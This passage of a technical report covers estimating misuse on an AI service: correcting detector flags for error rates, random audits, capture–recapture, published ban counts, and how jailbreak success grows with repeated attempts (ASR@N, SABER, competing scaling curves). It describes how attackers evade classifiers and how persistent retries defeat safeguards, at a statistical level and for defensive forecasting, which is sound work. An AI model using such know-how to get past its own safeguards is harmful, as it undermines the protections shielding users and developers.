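| 1 million | 1,000 | 3,400 to 16,600 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 7,800 to 12,200 |

With 100,000 known benign accounts, the developer cannot rule out that the service has no adversaries at all.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

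When false positives are few, or the interval runs below zero, simulation works better than the formula. Epitools, a set of online calculators for epidemiologists, describes sensitivity and specificity by Beta distributions, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. If a detector leaves x of r benign accounts unflagged, the distribution for specificity has parameters x + 1 and r − x + 1. The developer draws a sensitivity and a specificity at random from their distributions, calculates ε, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The developer should also vary the flagged share if it comes from a sample, and leave out draws that give a negative share.

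The estimate is valid only if the benign sample contains no adversarial accounts. Suppose the developer runs the detector on a million ordinary accounts and counts every flag as a false positive. About 100 of those accounts are adversarial, and the detector flags 95 of them. The measured false-positive rate is then 0.10949%, the same as the flagged share, so the formula returns an adversarial share of zero however many adversaries the service has. To avoid this, the developer has to investigate the flagged accounts in the sample and remove the real adversaries. Those investigations also measure precision directly, which is why random audits can give a narrower interval than the formula does.

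### Attackers the detector has not seen

The known adversarial accounts are also a biased sample. The developer either caught them or had its own testers create them with methods the testers already understood. Both kinds are easier to detect than accounts run by an attacker who has found a new method.

Axelsson describes a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which detection rates "fell sharply" on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise, which Axelsson suspected was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. The test may therefore have understated the false-alarm rate. Once a detector is on the market, attackers can also study what it detects and change their methods.

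Published figures for AI models have the same limitation. In automated tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models, Anthropic found that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) reported that a new classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model blocked one particular bypass, found by Amazon researchers, in over 99% of cases. Because Anthropic had trained the classifier to block that bypass, the 99% is good evidence that the repair worked but very weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one.

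If the developer overestimates sensitivity, it underestimates the adversarial share. Suppose half of the invented service's adversarial accounts use familiar methods, which the detector catches 95% of the time, and the other half use methods it catches 20% of the time. The true sensitivity is 57.5%. The detector flags 5,750 of the 10,000 adversarial accounts, and a developer that assumes 95% sensitivity estimates a total of about 6,050.

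A larger test on familiar attacks would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. It is better to try a range of sensitivities, as Edwards and colleagues suggest when validation data are lacking. With the invented service's original 109,490 flags, a sensitivity of 95% implies 10,000 adversarial accounts and a sensitivity of 50% implies 19,000. The low end of the range should come from attacks that the detector's designers did not know about. The range still covers only uncertainty about sensitivity, and slightly underestimating the false-positive rate could raise the estimate by thousands of accounts.

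### Flagging requests or flagging accounts

Many misuse classifiers classify requests or answers rather than accounts. In the invented service, 0.005% of requests are attempts. A request classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 475,000 attempts and about 10 million other requests, for a precision of 4.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still recovers the 500,000 attempts, but the developer needs to estimate the false-positive rate with half the error, because the share is half as large.

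Request flags do not convert easily into account flags. A benign account on the service sends about 100 requests a month. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, 9.5% of benign accounts will get at least one. A developer that treated every such account as suspicious would flag 9.5 million benign accounts along with the 10,000 adversarial ones, so only about one flagged account in 1,000 would be adversarial. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* reaches a similar conclusion about hackers, who are so rare that a user who triggers one alarm may still be more likely to be legitimate. It proposes waiting before acting on a signal, and an AI developer can similarly gather evidence over many requests before judging an account.

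Axelsson used the term "unit of analysis problem" for the choice of what to count as one event, and suggested that different kinds of intrusion need different units. For a misuse forecast, the better unit depends partly on which number the developer needs. A developer can estimate the number of attempts directly from request flags, but estimating it from the adversarial share also requires the number of attempts per account, which is uncertain. Request flags are also better when attackers spread their work over many accounts, or when a single message shows what the user wants, because a reviewer can then label it without guessing at the user's motives.

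Account flags are better for estimating ε and for detecting misuse that no single message reveals. For example, a request to find weaknesses in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief, and it may take the rest of the account's activity to tell which.

The two estimates also change by different amounts when the most active attackers learn to evade the detector. In the earlier example, 100 capable accounts made half of all attempts and obtained 900 of the 1,000 successes. If the detector stopped catching them, the estimated number of adversarial accounts would fall by 1%, which the developer might not notice. The estimated number of attempts would fall by half, which the developer would notice but could easily mistake for a real decline in attacks.

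### What developers publish

The most specific public figures concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first version refused 0.38% of production traffic. The newer system refused 0.05%, which the United Nations University, in a summary of the work, describes as a false-positive rate.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a two-stage system. According to UNU, a first stage that uses little compute flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and a larger classifier examines only those. Anthropic explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. On the invented service, the first stage would pass on 550 million of the 10 billion monthly requests, and the full system would refuse 5 million. Anything the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the sensitivity of the whole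 system cannot exceed that of its first stage.

Strictly, 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system refuses, including any real attempts. Because nearly all traffic is benign, this is close enough to the false-positive rate for most purposes, but not for estimating the adversarial share. If 0.005% of requests are attempts and the system catches them all, the true false-positive rate is about 0.045%, and if there are no attempts it is 0.05%. The difference between those two rates is the adversarial share the developer wants to estimate. Using 0.05% as the false-positive rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a share of zero, for the same reason as the sample of a million ordinary accounts did.

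Statements about statistical significance can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic reported that the first version's refusal rate on production traffic was not significantly higher than without the classifiers, so customers will probably not notice a difference. But 0.38% is 76 times the share of requests that are attempts on the invented service, so an increase far too small for such a test to detect could still add many more false refusals than there are real attempts.

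Error rates also change whenever a developer retrains its classifiers. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers set to block many requests it knew were probably benign, including almost all questions about biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Updates can also increase the number of flags. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives from another set of Fable 5 classifiers as the company refined them against new threats, and OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. A developer that kept using an old false-positive rate after such an increase would mistake the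 extra flags for more attackers. It has to measure the rate again after each update, and also when benign behaviour shifts, for instance because an outbreak in the news prompts millions of people to ask about a virus.

Finally, a classifier's false positives depend on what its developer wants to block, which may not match the definition of an adversarial account. Anthropic sorts security-related requests to Fable 5 into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It aims to block the high-risk dual-use category, which includes penetration testing, where testers break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Blocking a penetration tester is therefore not a false positive under Anthropic's policy, even though the tester is a benign user. A developer that used specificity measured against that policy in the formula would count every blocked tester as an adversary.

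## What fraud detection teaches about audits and missing labels

To correct a detector's flags, a developer needs accounts that someone has investigated and labelled as adversarial or benign. Banks have collected such labels on card payments for decades, but their investigators look mostly at payments that already seem suspicious. Customers' complaints reveal much of the fraud that investigators miss. AI developers seldom get complaints, so they have to audit accounts at random to find what their detectors miss.

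### How fraud teams get their labels

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes a routine in which a program gives each account or transaction a suspicion score. Investigators examine the highest scores because examining everything would cost too much. A fraud with a low score stays in the records as a legitimate transaction, and the bank may never know how many it has missed. If the bank trains its next detector on those records, the detector learns to treat that kind of fraud as normal.

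*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) models how banks check card payments for fraud, using help from an industrial partner. Automatic rules block the most obvious frauds. A classifier scores the payments that go through, and investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards and label their recent payments as fraudulent or genuine. Other payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them. If enough time passes without a dispute, the bank counts the payment as genuine.

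The bank therefore has a few fresh labels from suspicious cards and many old labels from everyone else. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested whether to keep the two sets apart, using 21.8 million online payments from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the remaining labels arrived a week late. They trained one classifier on each set of labels and averaged the two scores. In the later data, 77% of the payments in the alerts based on the averaged scores were fraudulent, compared with 61% for a single classifier trained on all the labels.

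The classifier trained only on investigators' labels is the most instructive for a misuse forecast. Its alerts were nearly as good, at 73%, but it was the worst of the five classifiers at ranking payments as a whole. Given a random fraud and a random genuine payment, it scored the fraud higher 87% of the time, compared with 96% for an ideal classifier given the true label of every recent payment. The investigators' labels came from cards that already looked risky, so the classifier had learned little about ordinary payments. A developer that studies only flagged accounts will likewise know little about ordinary accounts.

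The researchers tried to correct for the gap with importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled payments of a kind that investigators rarely check. With this weighting, the share of frauds among the alerts fell from 73% to 68% in the later data and to 59% in the earlier data. Investigators were more likely to check payments that looked riskier, so the correction reduced the influence of the payments most likely to be frauds. The correction worked when the researchers drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

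A developer that wants to estimate the adversarial share of its users cannot rely on investigations of only the highest-scoring accounts. All other accounts have no chance of selection, so no weighting can make the sample represent them.

Late labels are a problem because customers and fraudsters both change their behaviour. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined data from distant months to create a sudden change, the share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 12.5% for a classifier trained on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined system. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also treats fresh labels from investigators as very important for keeping up with such changes.

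Fraudsters also adapt to the checks. After the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, money launderers split their deposits into smaller sums. Bolton and Hand conclude pessimistically that perhaps "only the incompetent money launderers are detected". Old labels keep some value because new criminals keep arriving who don't know about past detection methods. But careless offenders will be overrepresented among those caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions, for example, workers at Cambodian scam operations who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

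### When nobody complains

Cardholder complaints reveal frauds that a bank's investigators missed. Suppose a bank suffers 2,000 frauds in a month, its investigators catch half, and cardholders report 90% of the rest. The bank then knows of 1,900 frauds. Without the complaints, it would know of only 1,000 and have no sign that the others existed.

AI developers are usually in that second position, since victims can seldom trace an attack to a model, and even people who work for an operation may not know what it is. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Developers do accept reports from users, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists these alongside the company's own detection systems.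 But when misuse happens in a private conversation, the only user who has seen it is normally the one responsible.

Adversarial use of a model resembles money laundering more than card fraud. Bolton and Hand note that card fraud is detected fairly early, while identifying a particular transfer as laundering may take years. Even then, investigators who go back through the records will not find all the related transfers. Banks can treat an undisputed card payment as genuine because cardholders read their statements, but a developer has no similar reason to treat an account as benign after a quiet month.

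### Drawing the audit sample

In an audit, reviewers investigate accounts the developer has chosen by a known random procedure. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check takes time away from investigating likely fraud. A developer therefore needs to reserve some reviewers' time for audits.

The developer first draws a random sample in which every account has the same chance of selection, including accounts that no detector flags as suspicious. Adversarial accounts are so rare that this sample will contain very few, so the developer also draws a second sample weighted towards suspicious accounts.

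The combined sample contains far too many suspicious accounts to represent the service. To correct for this, the developer counts each adversarial account it finds as 1/π accounts, where π is the account's chance of entering either sample:

estimated number of adversarial accounts = sum of 1/π over those found.

An account with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 when selected and zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average, even if the suspicion scores are poor.

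Suppose the invented service sorts its accounts into three bands by suspicion score. The high band contains 6,000 of the 10,000 adversarial accounts, the middle band 3,000 and the low band 1,000, although the developer does not know this. The uniform sample takes one account in 3,000. The second sample raises the chance of selection to 1 in 1,000 in the middle band and 1 in 20 in the high band. A typical result would be:

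| Suspicion score | Accounts | Chance of selection | Audits | Adversarial accounts found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Middle | 9.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Low | 90 million | 1 in 3,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 million | | 44,900 | 303 | 9,000 |

Without the weights, the developer would divide 303 by 44,900 and conclude that 0.67% of accounts are adversarial, 67 times the true share. The weighted estimate is 0.009%, with a standard error of about 2,500 accounts, compared with 4,700 for a uniform sample of the same size.

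Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the accounts that look least suspicious. The low band holds 1,000 adversarial accounts, but 30,000 audits had a 72% chance of finding none. Finding one would have added 3,000 to the estimate. The developer should report the bands separately, because a total of 9,000 doesn't show how uncertain the estimate for the low band is.

### What a clean audit can prove

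Finding nothing in 30,000 audits does put a limit on the share. If a fraction ε of accounts is adversarial, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the share at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly −ε, which gives

ε ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer needs 30,000 clean audits to bound the share at 0.01%. Even then, the low band in the example could contain up to 9,000 adversarial accounts (0.01% of 90 million), which equals the estimate for the entire service.

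An audit team working at the pace Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, 100 cases a day, would need 300 days for 30,000 audits. If the true share is 0.01%, the team should expect to find three adversarial accounts and has only a 5% chance of finding none. Finding one raises the upper bound on the share to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to 6.3/n. The team would have a 90% chance of finding none only if the service had no more than about 350 adversarial accounts.

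The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every adversarial account they examine. If they recognise only a fraction a, the bound becomes 3/(an). With a at 60%, 30,000 clean audits bound the share at 0.017%, and the team needs 50,000 to reach 0.01%. The developer can estimate a by mixing red-team accounts into the audit queue and counting how many the reviewers spot. That estimate is probably too high because reviewers, like detectors, do better on familiar attacks. Audits also cannot expose an attacker whose requests look entirely ordinary.

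Reviewers also mistake benign accounts for adversarial ones. If they do this for one benign account in 10,000, they will report about three false cases in 30,000 audits, as many as the real ones on the invented service. A second reviewer can check every reported case with little extra work because there are so few.

An account audit can also miss a small group that causes most of the damage. In the earlier example, 100 capable accounts obtained 900 of the service's 1,000 successes. If the developer audits 30,000 accounts chosen uniformly at random, the chance of including at least one of these 100 is 3%. If the developer picks 30,000 requests at random and audits the accounts that sent them, the chance rises to about 50%, because each capable account makes 2,500 attempts a month while an average account sends 100 requests. The weights 1/π then have to reflect how many requests each account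 sent.

### Two detectors and the accounts both miss

Estimating how many accounts a detector misses takes less work with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained half the population.

A developer can use two detectors as the two catches. Suppose investigators confirm 6,000 adversarial accounts among the first detector's flags and 5,000 among the second's, with 3,000 in both groups. The first detector caught 3,000 of the second's 5,000, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all adversarial accounts, the total is

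6,000 × 5,000 / 3,000 = 10,000.

The two detectors found 8,000 different accounts between them, so about 2,000 escaped both.

This reasoning requires the detectors to miss accounts independently. In practice they tend to miss the same ones, because a careful attacker is hard for any detector to catch. Suppose half of the 10,000 adversarial accounts are careless and each detector catches 90% of them, while the other half are careful and each detector catches 10%. Even if the detectors work independently within each half, the results mislead:

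| | Careless (5,000) | Careful (5,000) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first detector | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Caught by the second detector | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Caught by both | 4,050 | 50 | 4,100 |

The estimate is 5,000 × 5,000 / 4,100, or about 6,100. The detectors found 5,900 different accounts, so the developer would believe it had missed about 200 when it had missed 4,100. In general, the estimate equals the true number multiplied by s₁s₂/s₁₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities and s₁₂ is the fraction of adversarial accounts that both detectors catch. The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to miss the same accounts, because s₁₂ is then larger than s₁s₂, and too high when each tends to catch the accounts the other misses.

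Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same accounts. A classifier that reads conversations and an investigation that starts from payment records or outside tips would make a better pair than two classifiers trained on the same banned accounts. Even the better pair will probably miss some of the same accounts, so a developer should usually treat the resulting estimate as a rough minimum.

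### Counting the people behind the accounts

So far the audits have counted accounts, but one person or group may hold many. Bolton and Hand describe phone fraudsters who were cut off and then often called the same numbers from another account, which let investigators link the two. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a likely Russian influence operation that came back in a similar way. Some groups plan for losing accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes work notes in which the operators recommended backup social media accounts and kept their activities separate so that platforms would not notice the coordination.

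A single group can control thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies that were using Claude's answers to improve their own models, an average of about 8,000 per company.

Reviewers can estimate the number of groups from an audit if they find out how many accounts each group holds. A group with 200 accounts is 200 times as likely to appear in the audit as a person with one, so each of its accounts should count as 1/200 of a group. Suppose the invented service audits one account in 1,000 and finds ten adversarial accounts, eight from different groups of 200 and two from people with one account each. It estimates 10,000 adversarial accounts, but only 8 × 1,000/200 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,040 separate attackers. If the reviewers missed the links between accounts, they would report 10,000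 attackers.

Sometimes many people are behind one account. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account whose user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, described an operation that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff. Resellers can also pass many customers' requests through one account. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, a US government advisory of September 2026 said the companies it named used resellers as well as many accounts of their own.

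### Ban counts and threat reports

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and from the January and July 2026 updates to the latter.

| Period | Accounts banned | Rules that the accompanying text names |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage Policy |
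| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |

The count rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have increased, but better detection, stricter enforcement or a wave of automated sign-ups could have produced the same rise. The total also includes people whose only violation was using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and the company does not publish a breakdown by reason.

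Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts either, so a reader cannot turn the count into a share. Even with that total, the result would not be the adversarial share, because the count leaves out adversarial accounts that escaped detection. The count also adds up six months of bans, so an attacker who lost an account every week and opened a new one would be counted about 26 times.

Appeals are weak evidence of how many bans are wrongful. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of appealed bans and 0.4% of all bans. The true rate of wrongful bans could be well above 0.4%, because innocent users may switch to another service instead of appealing. It could be below 11%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

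Threat reports contain much more detail about far fewer cases. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers seven operations, including a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI cautions that its main evidence of the scam's scale is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. The June report on Chinese influence operations describes two "clusters" of banned accounts without giving the number of accounts in either. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

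Investigators find such cases by following leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation built around a supposed think tank. This is a sensible way to find dangerous groups, but nobody can calculate the probability that a given group would be found, so there is no π with which to weight the cases. An operation may also continue after a ban, where the developer can no longer see it. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of one Chinese network, the news site Philstar.com found part of it still active on X.

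Published figures can also serve their publishers' interests. Bolton and Hand repeat an observation that phone companies gave high estimates of fraud when they wanted tougher laws and low ones when they wanted to reassure customers. An AI company might likewise present a large ban count as proof of vigilance, though critics could see it as proof of widespread misuse.

A developer could give outsiders a usable estimate of the share of accounts that are adversarial by publishing the size of a random audit, the number of adversarial accounts its reviewers confirmed, and the fraction of planted test accounts the reviewers recognised. Anthropic's transparency page gives none of these figures.

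## From success per attempt to success per attacker

Detectors and audits estimate how many adversarial accounts a service has. The forecast also requires an estimate of how many of those accounts obtain prohibited help. A red team's 0.2% success rate is per attempt, and an attacker who fails can try again, so more than 0.2% of attackers will eventually succeed. The size of the increase depends on how often each attacker tries and on whether successes are spread evenly across requests or concentrated on a few easy ones.

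The simplest calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success, p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. An attacker then fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the invented service, p is 0.2% and N is 50, so 9.5% of the 10,000 adversarial accounts, or about 950, succeed at least once. The accounts obtain 1,000 successes in total, so nearly every success goes to a different account.

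The formula assumes that attempts are independent and share one p, and both assumptions are doubtful. Attempts are not independent if an attacker learns from each refusal, and p varies if some requests are easier than others or some attackers are more skilled. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* cautions that the formula may fail for both reasons.

The number of attempts also varies between attackers. In the earlier example, 100 capable accounts made 2,500 attempts each at a success rate of 0.36%, and 9,900 others made about 25 each at 0.04%. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives at least one success for practically all of the capable accounts and about 1% of the others. Roughly 200 accounts therefore succeed instead of 950, although the total number of successes is still 1,000.

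Repeating the same request can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a 50% success rate from sending each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with unchanged wording, to Llama 2, an old and small open model. A rough manual review put the rate at 42%. When the researchers sent each request only once, the judge that produced the 50% figure found no successes.

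### Goals of unequal difficulty

Researchers usually measure the success of repeated attacks by ASR@N, the fraction of harmful goals that an attack achieves at least once in N attempts. If each attacker pursues one goal, and attackers choose goals in the same proportions as they appear in the test, ASR@N is also the fraction of attackers who succeed within N attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the success rate differ from goal to goal. They call the rate for one goal θ and assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

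θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The mean of this distribution is α/(α + β). When α is well below 1, most goals have rates very close to zero and a few have much higher ones.

An attacker whose goal has rate θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. The expected share of goals still unreached after N attempts is the average of this quantity over the Beta distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N just raises its second exponent by N, so the average has an exact form:

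1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. As N grows, the ratio Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) approaches N^(−α), which gives the simpler approximation

ASR@N ≈ 1 − cN^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

A curve of this kind, in which the unreached share falls in proportion to a fixed power of N, is a power law.

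Suppose the success rates for goals on the invented service follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 49.9. The mean is 0.1/50, or 0.2%, as before. But half of the goals have rates below about 1 in 83,000, while the easiest 6% have rates above 1% and account for about two-thirds of all successes.

| Attempts per goal | All goals at 0.2% | Beta, exact | Beta, large-N approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
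| 50 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 63% | 21% | 21% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 37% |

Within 50 attempts, 6.7% of attackers, or about 670 accounts, succeed at least once. They still have 1,000 successes in total, because attackers with easy goals succeed repeatedly. For any given average success rate, variation in difficulty between goals lowers the number of attackers who succeed at least once.

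The difference is far larger for persistent attackers. One of the capable accounts, at 2,500 attempts a month, would make 5,000 in two months. With a common rate it would almost certainly succeed, but with the Beta distribution its chance is only 37%. With α at 0.1, halving the share of goals still unreached takes about 1,000 times as many attempts. A larger α makes the share fall faster. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the reverse.)

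The approximation fails at 50 attempts because it only works when N is much larger than β. Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. For the invented service, this adds 49.45 to N and brings the answer at 50 attempts back to 6.7%.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A developer cannot afford to send thousands of attempts at every goal each time it changes a safeguard. Feng and colleagues designed their method, which they call SABER, to predict ASR@N at large N from a small test. It estimates α and β from the number of successes on each goal, then extends the curve from the last measured point:

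predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts per goal in the test.

The test of SABER used 159 harmful queries from HarmBench, a public test set, with three types of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, for twelve combinations in all. Each combination was run 10,000 times per query to establish the true curve. SABER then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts per query, drawn at random. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the usual method.

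The usual method, often called a plug-in estimate, puts the success rate observed on each goal into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averages the results. If an attack succeeded on 2 of 100 attempts at a goal, the method treats that goal's rate as exactly 2%. If it never succeeded, the method treats the rate as zero and predicts that further attempts will never succeed. Many of those goals have nonzero rates that are too low to show up in 100 attempts, so the averaged prediction is too low.

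On the invented service, 100 attempts per goal would produce no success on 89.5% of goals. The plug-in estimate for 5,000 attempts would therefore be 10.5%, but the true figure is 37%. Putting the overall average of 0.2% into the formula would give nearly 100%, which is too high because the average spreads the successes on easy goals over the hard ones.

SABER avoids both errors by choosing the Beta distribution that makes the whole set of counts most likely. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low rate, not of a rate of zero. In one combination, the attack reached 92.6% of goals within 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 89.4%, and the plug-in estimate was 77.2%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach 95% of goals. In three tests, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

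Feng and colleagues also found that the better attack on one attempt can be the worse one over many. For a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, their fitted distributions imply a success rate of about 27% for an attack that used a trained model to write its text, and about 15% for one that made random changes to the request. The random changes had overtaken the trained attacker by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of goals, against 75% for the trained attacker. The trained attacker did very well on some goals and hardly ever succeeded on others. A developer that ranked the two attacks by their success on one attempt would have had the order wrong for anyone willing to try 15 times.

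These tests provide weaker support for using SABER on a strongly protected service. The fitted distributions in the twelve combinations have average success rates between about 3% and 68% per attempt, and every attack reached more than 70% of goals within 1,000 attempts. At the invented service's 0.2%, a test with 159 goals and 100 attempts each would produce successes on only about 17 goals, which is little evidence for estimating α. The prediction is sensitive to that estimate. Starting from 10.5% at 100 attempts, an α of 0.05 gives 26% at 5,000 attempts, 0.1 gives 39% (slightly above the exact answer), and 0.15 gives 50%.

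The Beta distribution is also an assumption. Feng and colleagues tested it statistically in each of the twelve combinations, and it passed in nine. In the other three, too many goals had observed rates close to 0% or 100%. SABER's remaining errors were mostly underestimates.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Any method that predicts beyond the tested number of attempts assumes a shape for the curve. Suppose that 90% of goals on the invented service are impossible and the other 10% succeed on 2% of attempts. The average is again 0.2%, and 6.4% of attackers succeed within 50 attempts, almost the same as the 6.7% under the Beta distribution. But within 5,000 attempts, only 10% succeed, compared with 37% under the Beta distribution. The plug-in estimate would be nearly right in this case.

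Feng and colleagues allow for impossible goals by assuming that a share π of goals have a success rate of exactly zero, which makes ASR@N level off at 1 − π. But no finite test can distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, so a developer has to justify π in some other way, such as by showing that a filter blocks every answer on a topic.

The power law was first observed empirically. According to Feng and colleagues, John Hughes and co-workers reported in 2024 that the logarithm of −log(ASR@N) falls roughly linearly as log N rises. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) almost equals the unreached share, so this is the same power law that the Beta model produces.

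Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the power law held when they sent harmful requests plainly but could break down when they added attack text to them. The unreached share then fell much faster, in proportion to

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The first factor is a power law and the second is an exponential, which dominates once N is large. The safest requests determine which pattern appears. If some have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the curve remains a power law. If every request has at least some minimum success rate, μ is positive and repeated attempts soon succeed on nearly every request. With a minimum rate of 0.1%, for example, less than 1% of requests would still have no success after 5,000 attempts each.

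When the researchers attacked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, they saw the exponential pattern, while a more capable GPT model stayed close to the power law. They conclude that the change from one pattern to the other depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. If so, a persistent attacker's chance of success might rise from moderate to near certain if a developer's safeguards weakened.

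*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects the fixed power law and attributes the exponential pattern to the finite list of test prompts. Any such list has a hardest prompt. Once an attack has succeeded on nearly all the others, the share of prompts still unbroken depends on that one alone. If each attempt on it has the same chance of success, the probability that every attempt has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts. On this account, the curve bends where the list runs out of hard prompts.

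Biroli tested the idea with 400 harmful prompts and up to 10,000 attempts on each. Random subsets of the prompts all followed the same general curve at first, but each bent away from it when its hardest prompt began to dominate. The bend came later in larger subsets, which suggests that it is not purely a property of the model. The exponent of the power law also changed before the bend, rising for one model from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

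If the logarithm of the success rate is normally distributed across goals, the exponent drifts. Extremely hard goals are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and long campaigns reach more goals than SABER predicts. That would fit the underestimates Feng and colleagues report. When Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, the Beta model's estimate of the share of goals left unreached was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one AI model and 1.9 for another, while the estimate from Biroli's model was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both.

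The subset test is good evidence that a short list of prompts can create the exponential pattern, but it does not rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation for their own results. Biroli's attacks made independent random changes to each prompt. Some of Halder and colleagues' attacks instead search step by step for text that works, and Biroli's model does not cover these. Both explanations also predict an earlier bend under a stronger attack, because a stronger attack raises the success rate on the hardest prompt in a list. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the Harvard experiments with several times as many prompts and checking whether the bend moves.

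Other shapes are possible. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates success to the attacker's computing resources and proposes a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The service's typical attacker makes 50 attempts, so a developer can avoid choosing a curve for that attacker by testing each goal at least 50 times. The choice matters for the few attackers who make thousands of attempts, and a forecast for them should give a range of results from several curves.

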